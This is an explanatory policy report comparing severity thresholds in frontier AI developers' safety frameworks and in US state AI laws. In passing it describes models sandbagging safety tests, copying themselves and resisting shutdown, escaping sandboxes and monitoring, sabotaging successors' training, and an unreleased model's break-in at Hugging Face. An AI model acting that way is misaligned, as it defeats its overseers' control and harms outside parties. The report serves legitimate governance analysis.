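# How AI developers' safety frameworks and state laws define severe harm

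## The documents compared and what a severity definition does in each

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on the most serious dangers those models might pose, and since 2025 three US states have passed laws on the same dangers. Each policy or law has to define how bad an outcome must be before it counts, and the thresholds differ widely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves the term "severe harm" for outcomes that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that do economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), "catastrophic risk" under that state's law begins at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" only $200 billion, OpenAI's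 threshold is about 40 times higher in casualties and 200 times higher in dollars.

OpenAI and California use their figures for different purposes, so the gap between the figures doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI worries about far fewer harms than California does. A severity definition is the wording or figures that set how bad an outcome must be to count, and it matters only through the decisions that depend on it.

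### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's own published policy for finding and managing the most serious risks of its models. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, proposed the idea in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), one company piloted a policy in September 2023, sixteen companies promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to write their own, four more joined them later, and by December 2025 twelve had published one. The companies did this voluntarily, and their policies cover different risks. Cohere's includes malware and illegal discrimination, while most of the others concentrate on biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

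Nine of the twelve companies use capability thresholds, which are described levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. Using abilities is practical because a developer can test before release whether a model helps a beginner through difficult laboratory work, but cannot count the victims of an attack that has not happened.

OpenAI's handling of biological weapons shows how a severity definition relates to a capability threshold. If its staff can describe a plausible way for a capability to lead to severe harm, and the capability meets several other criteria, OpenAI makes it a "Tracked Category" and measures it in new models. The three current categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each one, OpenAI writes a threat model, an account of who might do what with an AI model's help, and uses it to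 set capability levels.

OpenAI rates a model "High" if it gives someone with only basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A model is "Critical" if an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could itself take a biological threat through the full cycle of engineering or synthesis with no human involved. A High model needs security controls, and it needs safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access. At Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level.

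OpenAI uses its severity definition to choose which dangers to track, and a capability threshold to determine when safeguards are required. Checking whether a model has reached the High threshold doesn't require a figure for deaths. OpenAI uses the definition again when it judges whether its safeguards have reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release the model.

Deciding that a model has reached a threshold also takes judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that the company wrote with regulators in mind, describes the process. OpenAI's routine tests measure proxies for the relevant ability. Some can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but none can establish alone that it has, so the company also weighs expert testing and outside evaluations. It has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold only because it could not show otherwise.

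Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, structure their safety frameworks in the same way. In the version that METR quotes, Anthropic pairs each threshold with required safeguards. One threshold concerns models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This threshold is close to OpenAI's High level for biology, although Anthropic describes severity in words and OpenAI uses numbers.

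Google DeepMind sets its "Critical Capability Levels" by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then working out the minimum set of abilities a model would need to follow them. Its level for the same group of weapons refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Because the threshold itself includes the word "severe", a tester can hardly apply it without some idea of what the word means.

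### Which documents, and their status in December 2026

Some developers also publish a compliance framework, a document separate from their safety framework, to meet a legal duty. SB 53 requires a "frontier AI framework", and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet that requirement. Titles don't distinguish compliance frameworks from safety frameworks, since Microsoft's voluntary safety framework is also called the Frontier Governance Framework.

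| Document | Kind | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Safety framework | 15 April 2025 | Categories and thresholds in use; rewrite announced in August 2026 |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy | Safety framework | Version 2.2 in METR's December 2025 survey | In use, subject to periodic revision |
| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework | Safety framework | Version 3.0 in the same survey | In use, subject to periodic revision |
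| OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework | Compliance framework | Written for SB 53 and the EU code of practice | In use alongside the Preparedness Framework |
| Anthropic: Frontier Compliance Framework | Compliance framework | Written to meet legal duties | In use alongside the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| California SB 53 | Statute | Signed 29 September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Statute | Signed December 2025 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
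| Illinois SB 315 | Statute | Signed July 2026 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

The entry for the Preparedness Framework is the least settled, because OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the document. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the announcement to OpenAI's conclusion that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, and to a break-in by another of its unreleased models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI believed that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a new model published on 17 November, still organised its assessment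 by the framework's tracked categories and its High and Critical levels.

OpenAI deliberately maintains two frameworks. The Frontier Governance Framework covers what the law requires in California and under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework still sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks, including where its practice goes beyond the law. OpenAI warns that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

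Among the statutes, only SB 53 is already in effect. It took effect in January 2026, though CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of nine state, international and industry texts by a Washington think tank, mistakenly gives the date as January 2027. A few of the law's provisions do start in 2027, including the state's first anonymised annual summaries of safety incidents.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California acted, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. Legislators then amended it, and the final text is much closer to California's law than the version they first passed. The law firm Morrison Foerster dates the signing of the Illinois law to July 2026. All three laws draw to some degree on a tougher California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. That bill would have required developers to be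 able to shut a model down completely, and CSIS found no such provision in the later state texts.

### Whom the laws cover

SB 53 sorts companies by the computing power used to train their models and then by revenue. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion steps of arithmetic), so a company can come under the law before it has a finished model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

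Large frontier developers have the heaviest duties. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model, with details such as its release date and intended uses, but only large ones must also publish a full framework on catastrophic risk. The California Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and may recommend changes. New York's legislators first considered a test based partly on what a model cost to train, then adopted California's combination of computing power and revenue.

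It is uncertain how many companies this covers. CSIS relied on public estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three models above 10^26 operations: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. CSIS therefore concluded that only OpenAI and xAI would qualify. This is probably an undercount, since public estimates can leave out models whose developers disclose little about training. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide that METR published for laboratory staff, also names Google and Anthropic among the developers subject to Californian and European rules.

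Computing power is also only a stand-in for danger. In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to SB 53, but less to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because that framework applies regardless of any legal compute threshold.

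### Four jobs for one definition

Across these documents, a severity definition can determine which risks to study, when safeguards apply, what a developer must disclose, and what it must report.

A severity definition helps developers select which capabilities to track. OpenAI tracks hacking ability partly because its staff can trace a plausible path from that ability to severe harm. A severity definition can also help trigger safeguards. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. The severity definition applied indirectly in this case, through the capability threshold, so nobody had to show that thousands of people would die.

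The statutes use their severity definitions to determine what developers must disclose. In California, a large frontier developer must publish its approach to catastrophic risk, so it may leave out a danger that could never reach the law's casualty or property damage thresholds. A frontier developer that discovers that a catastrophic risk has materialised must notify the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to Kodama and Chen.

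The duty to report incidents depends only partly on the figures. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which also include any death or injury resulting from a developer's loss of control over a model, even if only one person is injured. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours, regardless of how many people are at risk.

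SB 53 combines the state's definition of harm with the companies' use of capability thresholds. It requires large frontier developers to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The law sets how large the harm must be, but each developer decides what a model must be able to do before that harm becomes a realistic prospect. Once a developer has included its thresholds in the framework that SB 53 requires, it is legally bound to follow them.

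## OpenAI's definition: thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars

OpenAI has published two versions of its severity definition, and only the dollar figure is the same in both. The first, in a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of 18 December 2023, defined "catastrophic risk" as any risk that could lead to "the severe harm or death of many individuals" or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The term included existential risk, the danger that humanity might not survive.

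In version 2 of its safety framework, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI replaced "catastrophic risk" with "severe harm" and specified roughly how many casualties would qualify. It also changed the list of dangers it tracks and the rule for releasing a model.

| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Term defined | Catastrophic risk | Severe harm |
| Casualties | Severe harm or death of "many individuals" | Death or grave injury of "thousands of people" |
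| Economic damage | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Existential risk | Named as included | Not named |
| Tracked areas | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | A score of Medium or below with safeguards in place | For a model at High or above, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

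The beta used "severe harm" to mean nonfatal harm to an individual. Version 2 uses it to mean the whole outcome being defined, and calls nonfatal harm to an individual "grave injury" instead.

The new casualty wording is probably narrower. An attack that killed 400 people could count as harm to "many individuals" but would fall well short of thousands. Leaving out existential risk made less difference, because any event that threatened humanity's survival would kill far more than thousands of people.

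In version 2, OpenAI doesn't say how many thousands it means, over what period it would count deaths, or whether it would add up many small losses. If one piece of malicious software cost a million small businesses $200,000 each, the total would be $200 billion, but the definition alone doesn't settle whether that is one severe harm or a million lesser ones. OpenAI would probably add up the losses, since one of its stated worries about hacking is a large rise in the volume of ordinary attacks.

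OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. That reason doesn't explain why the threshold is thousands of casualties rather than hundreds. OpenAI gives no calculation for the casualty figure or the dollar figure.

### How a risk qualifies for tracking

OpenAI first uses the definition when it decides which capabilities to track. Version 2 lists five criteria, partly inspired by a framework from Meta, and a risk must meet all of them:

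1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: at least one plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm, as the framework defines it.
4. Net new: without frontier AI, and with tools such as those of 2021, the same kind of attacker could not bring about the outcome at the same scale and cost.
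5. Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy can stop it from following.

A risk can be "net new" even if the type of harm was already possible. Governments have long been able to make biological weapons, but a model that let a lone amateur make one would create a new risk because the attacker is different. The last criterion is stricter. It excludes damage that builds up slowly and that people could repair along the way, however large the total.

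A risk can therefore be severe enough and still not qualify. Nuclear weapons could kill thousands of people, yet OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities out of its tracked categories in 2025. It explained that much of the necessary expertise is classified, that building a bomb also takes materials that are hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. These capabilities are now one of five "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies without setting High and Critical thresholds. The others include sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a safety test than it would under real conditions, and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown.

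OpenAI makes AI self-improvement a tracked category even though faster AI research doesn't kill anyone by itself. It is concerned that new abilities and dangers could emerge faster than its staff could identify and control them, and that people could lose control of the AI system itself. It would take more steps for this to cause thousands of casualties than for a pathogen to do so, and those steps are much harder to specify. Whether self-improvement counts as "severe" is debatable, and OpenAI doesn't estimate the damage.

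### What separates High from Critical

Each tracked category has two capability thresholds. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, while a Critical capability presents a meaningful risk of opening a new kind of route with no ready precedent. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that introduced version 2, draws the same distinction. The definition of severe harm is the same at both levels, so a higher expected death toll alone doesn't move a model from High to Critical.

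The framework's table of thresholds contains one estimate of deaths. OpenAI thinks a new biological agent comparable to those in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's most dangerous class could cause millions of deaths. This estimate is for a type of pathogen, and OpenAI doesn't recalculate it for each model. For hacking, the table refers only to "catastrophe", and for self-improvement it mentions no deaths or financial losses.

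OpenAI has also moved the thresholds without changing the dollar figure. Under the beta, a model could reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws across all software projects. Version 2 requires this only in many well-defended critical systems, which is easier.

For biological weapons, OpenAI moved part of the Critical threshold in the opposite direction. The beta rated a model Critical if its help would let anyone create a known biological threat. Version 2 drops that clause and rates a model High if it helps beginners create known threats. The beta barred OpenAI from developing a Critical model further unless safeguards brought its score down to High, while version 2 lets OpenAI keep developing a High model as long as it has strong security controls. People who agree about what counts as severe harm could still disagree about where to set these thresholds.

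### Cybersecurity, from harm to safeguard

Cybersecurity shows how OpenAI gets from the severity definition to a decision about a model. The reasoning starts with an outcome that would meet the definition, such as attackers taking over industrial or military systems and causing thousands of deaths. The next step is to work out what currently holds such attackers back. OpenAI gave much of its answer in 2023, when it said that few people have the skill to carry out a serious cyberattack and that the most valuable exploits (working methods of taking advantage of a software flaw) are scarce.

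The thresholds describe models that would make hacking skill and exploits plentiful. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days, flaws the software's makers don't yet know about, in many well-defended critical systems with no human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

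OpenAI then tests for these abilities using a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, with the most capable settings and the best supporting software available. It compares the scores with "indicative thresholds" that it set in advance. It treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since other people may later find ways to make the model perform better.

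The scores go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper investigation. OpenAI says the decision also reflects "holistic judgment" about all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were.

OpenAI applied the Critical threshold to its Astra model in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company quoted the threshold's capability wording, reported strong results in early tests, and concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It gave no estimate of casualties or economic losses.

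Once a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires the same security controls and misuse safeguards as it does for biology. It also requires safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developers' intentions) before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI added this requirement because a model that is skilled at hacking and can act on its own for long periods might break through the sandboxes and monitoring used to control it. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and limit every other risk.

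### When safeguards are good enough

OpenAI uses the severity definition again when it decides whether a High model is safe to release. The model's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, the same test applies during development too.

To apply the test, OpenAI's staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, match each one to specific safeguards, give evidence that those safeguards work, and assess the remaining risk. For misuse by hackers, the company might argue that the model reliably refuses harmful requests, that monitoring would catch attackers before they did unacceptable damage, or that only trustworthy people will have access.

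Some of this evidence is numerical. OpenAI suggests measuring how quickly it can fix a newly discovered jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. It could also count how many accounts its testers open without detection. These numbers measure how well a safeguard performs, but OpenAI doesn't convert them into a probability that thousands of people will die. It also doesn't state what probability would be acceptable, so the Safety Advisory Group couldn't use the framework to decide whether a 1% chance of severe harm was low enough.

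Under the beta, OpenAI planned to run the same capability tests on a model with and without its safeguards, and to release it only if the score with safeguards was Medium or lower. OpenAI later called this approach flawed and began to assess each safeguard separately. This is a closer check of whether safeguards would withstand a determined attacker, but it relies more on the judgement of the people reading the report.

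The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the group. The board can reverse the decision, and one of its committees can review it. All of these people work for OpenAI or sit on its board.

OpenAI may relax its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

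### Harms below the bar

One objection to such a high bar is that a company could do a great deal of damage without reaching it. For example, if a model's conversations contributed to the deaths of 300 vulnerable users, this would not count as a severe harm under OpenAI's definition. Those deaths alone would not qualify the ability involved as a tracked category, so the framework would not require OpenAI to set a threshold for it or hold back a release.

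Persuasion is the clearest real example. The beta tracked it as a category and rated a model High if it could match the influence of someone able to change opinion across a whole country. OpenAI warned that such a model "could dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes". OpenAI removed the category in version 2, and Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) mentioned the downgrading of mass manipulation in its headline.

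OpenAI said it removed persuasion because persuasion risks don't fit the framework's criteria and many of them need society-wide solutions. It did not say which criteria they fail. A manipulated election in a large country could plausibly lead to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so persuasion could meet the severity criterion. It may fit less well with the requirement that harm be immediate or beyond remedy, because political damage often builds up gradually. If so, the framework can exclude a serious danger for reasons other than the size of the harm.

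OpenAI's general reply is that its other safety work covers a wide range of risks, including many below its threshold for severe harm. For persuasion, it points to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, its limits on political campaigning with its products, and its investigations of influence operations. OpenAI's *Safety*, a running list of its safety posts, provides evidence of such work, including a post from October 2026 on disrupting deceptive "false front" operations and another on new protections for teenagers.

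This is a fair answer to the charge that OpenAI ignores lesser harms, but a weaker one to the complaint that the framework's release rules don't cover them. OpenAI has promised not to release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. The Preparedness Framework contains no similar promise about persuasion or about harm to a few hundred people.

The objection is weaker within the tracked categories, because a safeguard that stops a model from helping to make a dangerous pathogen works whether the attacker hopes to kill 50 people or 50,000. But it still applies when OpenAI judges the remaining risk. If a model's safeguards reliably prevented cyberattacks on power grids but allowed frequent thefts from small firms, the Safety Advisory Group could find, consistent with OpenAI's definition, that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm.

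### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI's announcement of 18 August 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, did not include a new framework. OpenAI wrote that it "will evolve" the existing one to bring its monitoring, alignment and security safeguards together across training and deployment. The word "rewriting" came from press reports such as Constantin's. OpenAI gave no date for a new version and did not mention the definition of severe harm.

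OpenAI's later posts suggest the work was still under way in the autumn. When it rated Astra Critical on 1 September, the company linked to the April 2025 framework. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, with early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about the risks of a training run. It was still working on a framework to codify those practices. The list of safety posts shows no new Preparedness Framework between 7 October and 9 November, and the GPT-6.2 system card of 17 November used the existing categories and levels.

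OpenAI had published no known replacement by early December 2026, so version 2 still stands, with its definition of severe harm unchanged. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level, but Astra reached that level first.

The reasons OpenAI gave in August concern how it protects models during training, and they don't require changing the casualty or dollar figures. But they do show a limit of a framework built around severe harm. The break-in at Hugging Face helped persuade OpenAI to slow its training, even though it came nowhere near causing thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To cover similar incidents, the new framework would need some requirements that apply far below the current threshold.

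## Anthropic and Google DeepMind: severity described in words

Anthropic once used almost the same figures as OpenAI. In September 2023, three months before OpenAI's beta framework, Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined catastrophic risks as large-scale devastation, such as "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". By October 2024, Anthropic had dropped the figures from its definition. It now describes catastrophic risk in words, as Google DeepMind does with severe harm, so readers have to infer how much harm each company means from its capability thresholds.

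Anthropic put nine versions of its policy into effect in less than three years. Five of them show how the wording changed.

| Version | In effect from | Meaning of "catastrophic" | Scale in the thresholds for biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Large-scale devastation, with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars as examples | A substantially higher risk of "catastrophic" misuse, so the figures apply |
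| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | No definition in the introduction or glossary | None |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | No definition in the introduction or glossary | None, though a second threshold concerns more skilled attackers |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | The most severe potential harms, in the plain meaning of the word | Known weapons: "catastrophic damages". Novel weapons: damage far beyond that of COVID-19 |
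| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Same as 3.0 | Known weapons: same as 3.0. Novel weapons: consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19 |

### The 2023 figures and how they disappeared

Besides setting a size, Anthropic's 2023 definition counted only damage that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without the model. "Directly" must have included harm done by people using a model, because one of the two sources of catastrophe that Anthropic named was people misusing a model to create weapons or mount cyberattacks. In a footnote, Anthropic explained that it wanted to leave out broader social processes in which AI plays an indirect part, which it considered important but outside the policy's scope. It added that the worst catastrophes could go far beyond the definition's figures.

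The figures mattered because Anthropic used "catastrophe" in that sense throughout the policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Models at the first level, such as a chess program, obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, and models at the second showed early signs of dangerous abilities. A model reached the third level if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities. A critic of one of these decisions could therefore ask whether the model made an event with thousands of deaths more likely.

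In version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of "catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, but the introduction, capability thresholds and glossary no longer gave a size for that harm. The changelog describes eleven notable changes but doesn't mention this one.

Anthropic may have thought that it no longer needed the figures. The new weapons threshold was based on a model's ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds, not on how much harm would result. Taken literally, it would cover help with a crude chemical device that could hurt a dozen people. Anthropic said in a footnote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. Instead, it kept a list of capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. It considered the list sensitive and did not make it public, but planned to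 share it with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

The same policy gave no number for how many people AI might kill, but it did give one for how fast AI might improve. To identify when AI would dramatically accelerate AI research, Anthropic estimated how fast "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better methods, had grown between 2018 and 2024. It multiplied yearly growth of 4.2 times in computing power, 2.8 times from better algorithms and 3 times from improvements made after training, which comes to about 35 times a year. Two years of progress in one year would then mean growth of 35 squared, or roughly 1,000 times.

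Version 2.1, in March 2025, added a second weapons threshold, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) retained. It covered models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic defined substantial help as raising a team with the skills of new PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. A world-class team could presumably build worse weapons than an undergraduate, so the threshold implied greater harm, but it measured only the attackers' skill.

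### Version 3 and the plain meaning of "catastrophic"

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. It redefined catastrophic risk in the first footnote of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), where the term refers "generally" to the gravest harms that advanced AI might cause, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic wrote that it was using the term in its plain meaning and was not adopting any statutory definition. It addresses the specific thresholds in laws such as SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. The footnote is unchanged in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

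These examples are far larger than the ones from 2023. A chemical attack that killed 5,000 people in one city would have been a catastrophe under version 1.0. It would not threaten humanity's existence, and it probably wouldn't destabilise global systems. The words "generally" and "such as" still allow the attack to count, and Anthropic probably didn't mean to exclude it. The first threshold in version 3.4 still concerns weapons that someone with an undergraduate science degree could make with a model's help. Anthropic also still promises to keep the protections it developed for its third safety level in place for such models.

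Anthropic's definition of severe harm also has fewer consequences than it did in 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, point out that Anthropic no longer implies that it will pause if it can't keep risks acceptable. Many of the stronger safeguards are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow on its own. At several thresholds, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that users will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm.

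Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In each one, it must explain how it decides which catastrophic risks to assess, analyse the risk that remains after safeguards, and discuss whether the benefits of its models justify that risk. The reports may therefore reveal more than the policy does about what Anthropic's staff count as catastrophic. Anthropic (2026) says on its page of policy updates that the reports "quantify risk", but the policy doesn't require it to express the risk in deaths, dollars or probabilities. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a report's assessment is adequate. The officer also settles questions about what the policy means.

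### COVID-19 as a benchmark

Anthropic's clearest statement of scale since 2023 is a comparison with COVID-19. Version 3 of its framework has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic set the threshold for novel weapons at models that could significantly help attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, make and use weapons that could cause damages "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19".

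Anthropic revised this threshold in version 3.3, in May, "to better track the threat model of concern". By version 3.4, in July, the threshold covered weapons that could cause events with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". This lowered the amount of harm required. A pathogen that could cause another pandemic of about the same size meets the July threshold but would not have met the February one.

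At the same time, Anthropic raised the level of ability it looks for. Significant help is no longer enough, and the model must now be able to replace the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to making such weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes. The model would have to enable this team to do everything from designing the agent to releasing it. With only the best AI models of 2023, the team would need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to do the same work. Because the threshold now requires less harm but more ability, it's hard to tell whether a model would reach it sooner or later than under the February version.

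COVID-19 killed millions of people, so the benchmark is roughly a thousand times higher than the "thousands of deaths" of 2023. Unlike a single number, it covers deaths, illness, economic loss and social disruption together, without converting one into another. It is also imprecise, because estimates of the pandemic's death toll differ by millions, depending on whether they include only confirmed cases, and part of the economic loss came from government measures to slow the virus. Anthropic doesn't specify which consequences a new event would have to match, so it is unclear whether a pathogen that killed 500,000 people but led governments to close schools and borders for two years would be comparable.

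This may not matter much in practice. An evaluator has to judge whether a weapon could start a global pandemic, which doesn't require predicting the death toll to the nearest million.

### Anthropic's other thresholds

None of the other three thresholds in version 3.4 has a benchmark like this. The threshold for known weapons requires "serious potential for catastrophic damages", which relies on the plain meaning in the first footnote. This wording still excludes the crude device that the 2024 wording would have covered.

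The next threshold concerns misaligned AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets. A model reaches it if it could plausibly commit sabotage that results in "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Anthropic thinks the most likely setting in the near term is a major AI company, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with evidence about their safety. The word "global" roughly indicates the size of the later catastrophe. But the immediate harm is a change in probability, and Anthropic doesn't say whether a rise from 1% to 2% would be substantial.

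The last threshold, for automated research, refers to threats to international security and rapid disruptions to the global balance of power. Anthropic uses numbers here, but they again measure speed and cost. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also applies if AI progress reaches double its usual rate, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend looks likely to speed up further. In Anthropic's example, the baseline is a year in which computing power and efficiency each triple, a ninefold gain, so double that rate would be an 81-fold gain (9 times 9) in one year.

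Versions 2.0 and 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set no formal threshold for cyber operations but listed them as a capability that the company would keep assessing. Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 no longer mentioned cyber operations and also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic gave no explanation in the policy, and Williams and Freund suggest that the company may consider these risks unlikely to lead to catastrophic harm.

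If they are right, the difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions of severe harm could help explain why OpenAI tracks hacking and Anthropic's policy doesn't. An attack on a power grid that killed 3,000 people would meet OpenAI's definition but fall well short of the destabilisation of global systems that Anthropic's describes. This is only a possible explanation, since a large enough cyberattack could meet both definitions.

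### Google DeepMind's "severe scale"

Google DeepMind uses "severe" much as OpenAI does, for the harms its safety framework is meant to prevent, but it doesn't attach a number to the word. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, published on 17 April 2026, has five Critical Capability Levels and two lower levels, called Tracked Capability Levels.

| Level | Kind | Harm in the wording | Other test in the wording |
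|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear uplift 1 | Critical | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" | Helps attackers with low to medium resources |
| Cyber uplift 1 | Critical | Same phrase | Helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks |
| Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | Critical | Same phrase | Systematically changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations |
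| AI research acceleration 1 | Critical | None | Has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
| AI research automation 1 | Critical | None | Can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear uplift | Tracked | "Significant but not severe harm" | Helps attackers with low to medium resources |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Tracked | None | Google DeepMind can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control |

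Only the three critical levels for misuse contain the word "severe". Google DeepMind explains elsewhere in the framework that the two research levels mark the point at which risks "may reach a severe scale". An evaluator can apply the research levels without deciding what "severe" means, because they depend only on how fast research is moving or how much of it a model can do.

For misuse, the evaluator has to estimate "additional expected harm". Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 200,000 people by one percentage point, it adds 2,000 expected deaths a year (0.01 × 200,000). A model that led to 100 more attacks a year, each killing 20 people, would add the same number.

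Google DeepMind doesn't explain whether both models would count. "Expected harm at severe scale" could mean that the total has to be severe, in which case the two models are equally dangerous. Or it could mean that each attack has to be severe, which would exclude the second model. OpenAI's definition also leaves unclear whether many small losses add up to one severe harm.

Google DeepMind defines "additional" more clearly, in a footnote, as relative to a world without generative AI. OpenAI similarly compares with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, compares with a world that has the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents a company from arguing that its model adds little danger because rival models are just as dangerous.

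Google DeepMind does allow that argument later, when it decides whether the remaining risk of a misuse level is acceptable. It may then consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If similar models have few safeguards, it treats the risk added by releasing another as probably low. So a model could cause additional harm at severe scale compared with a world without generative AI, but very little compared with the models already available.

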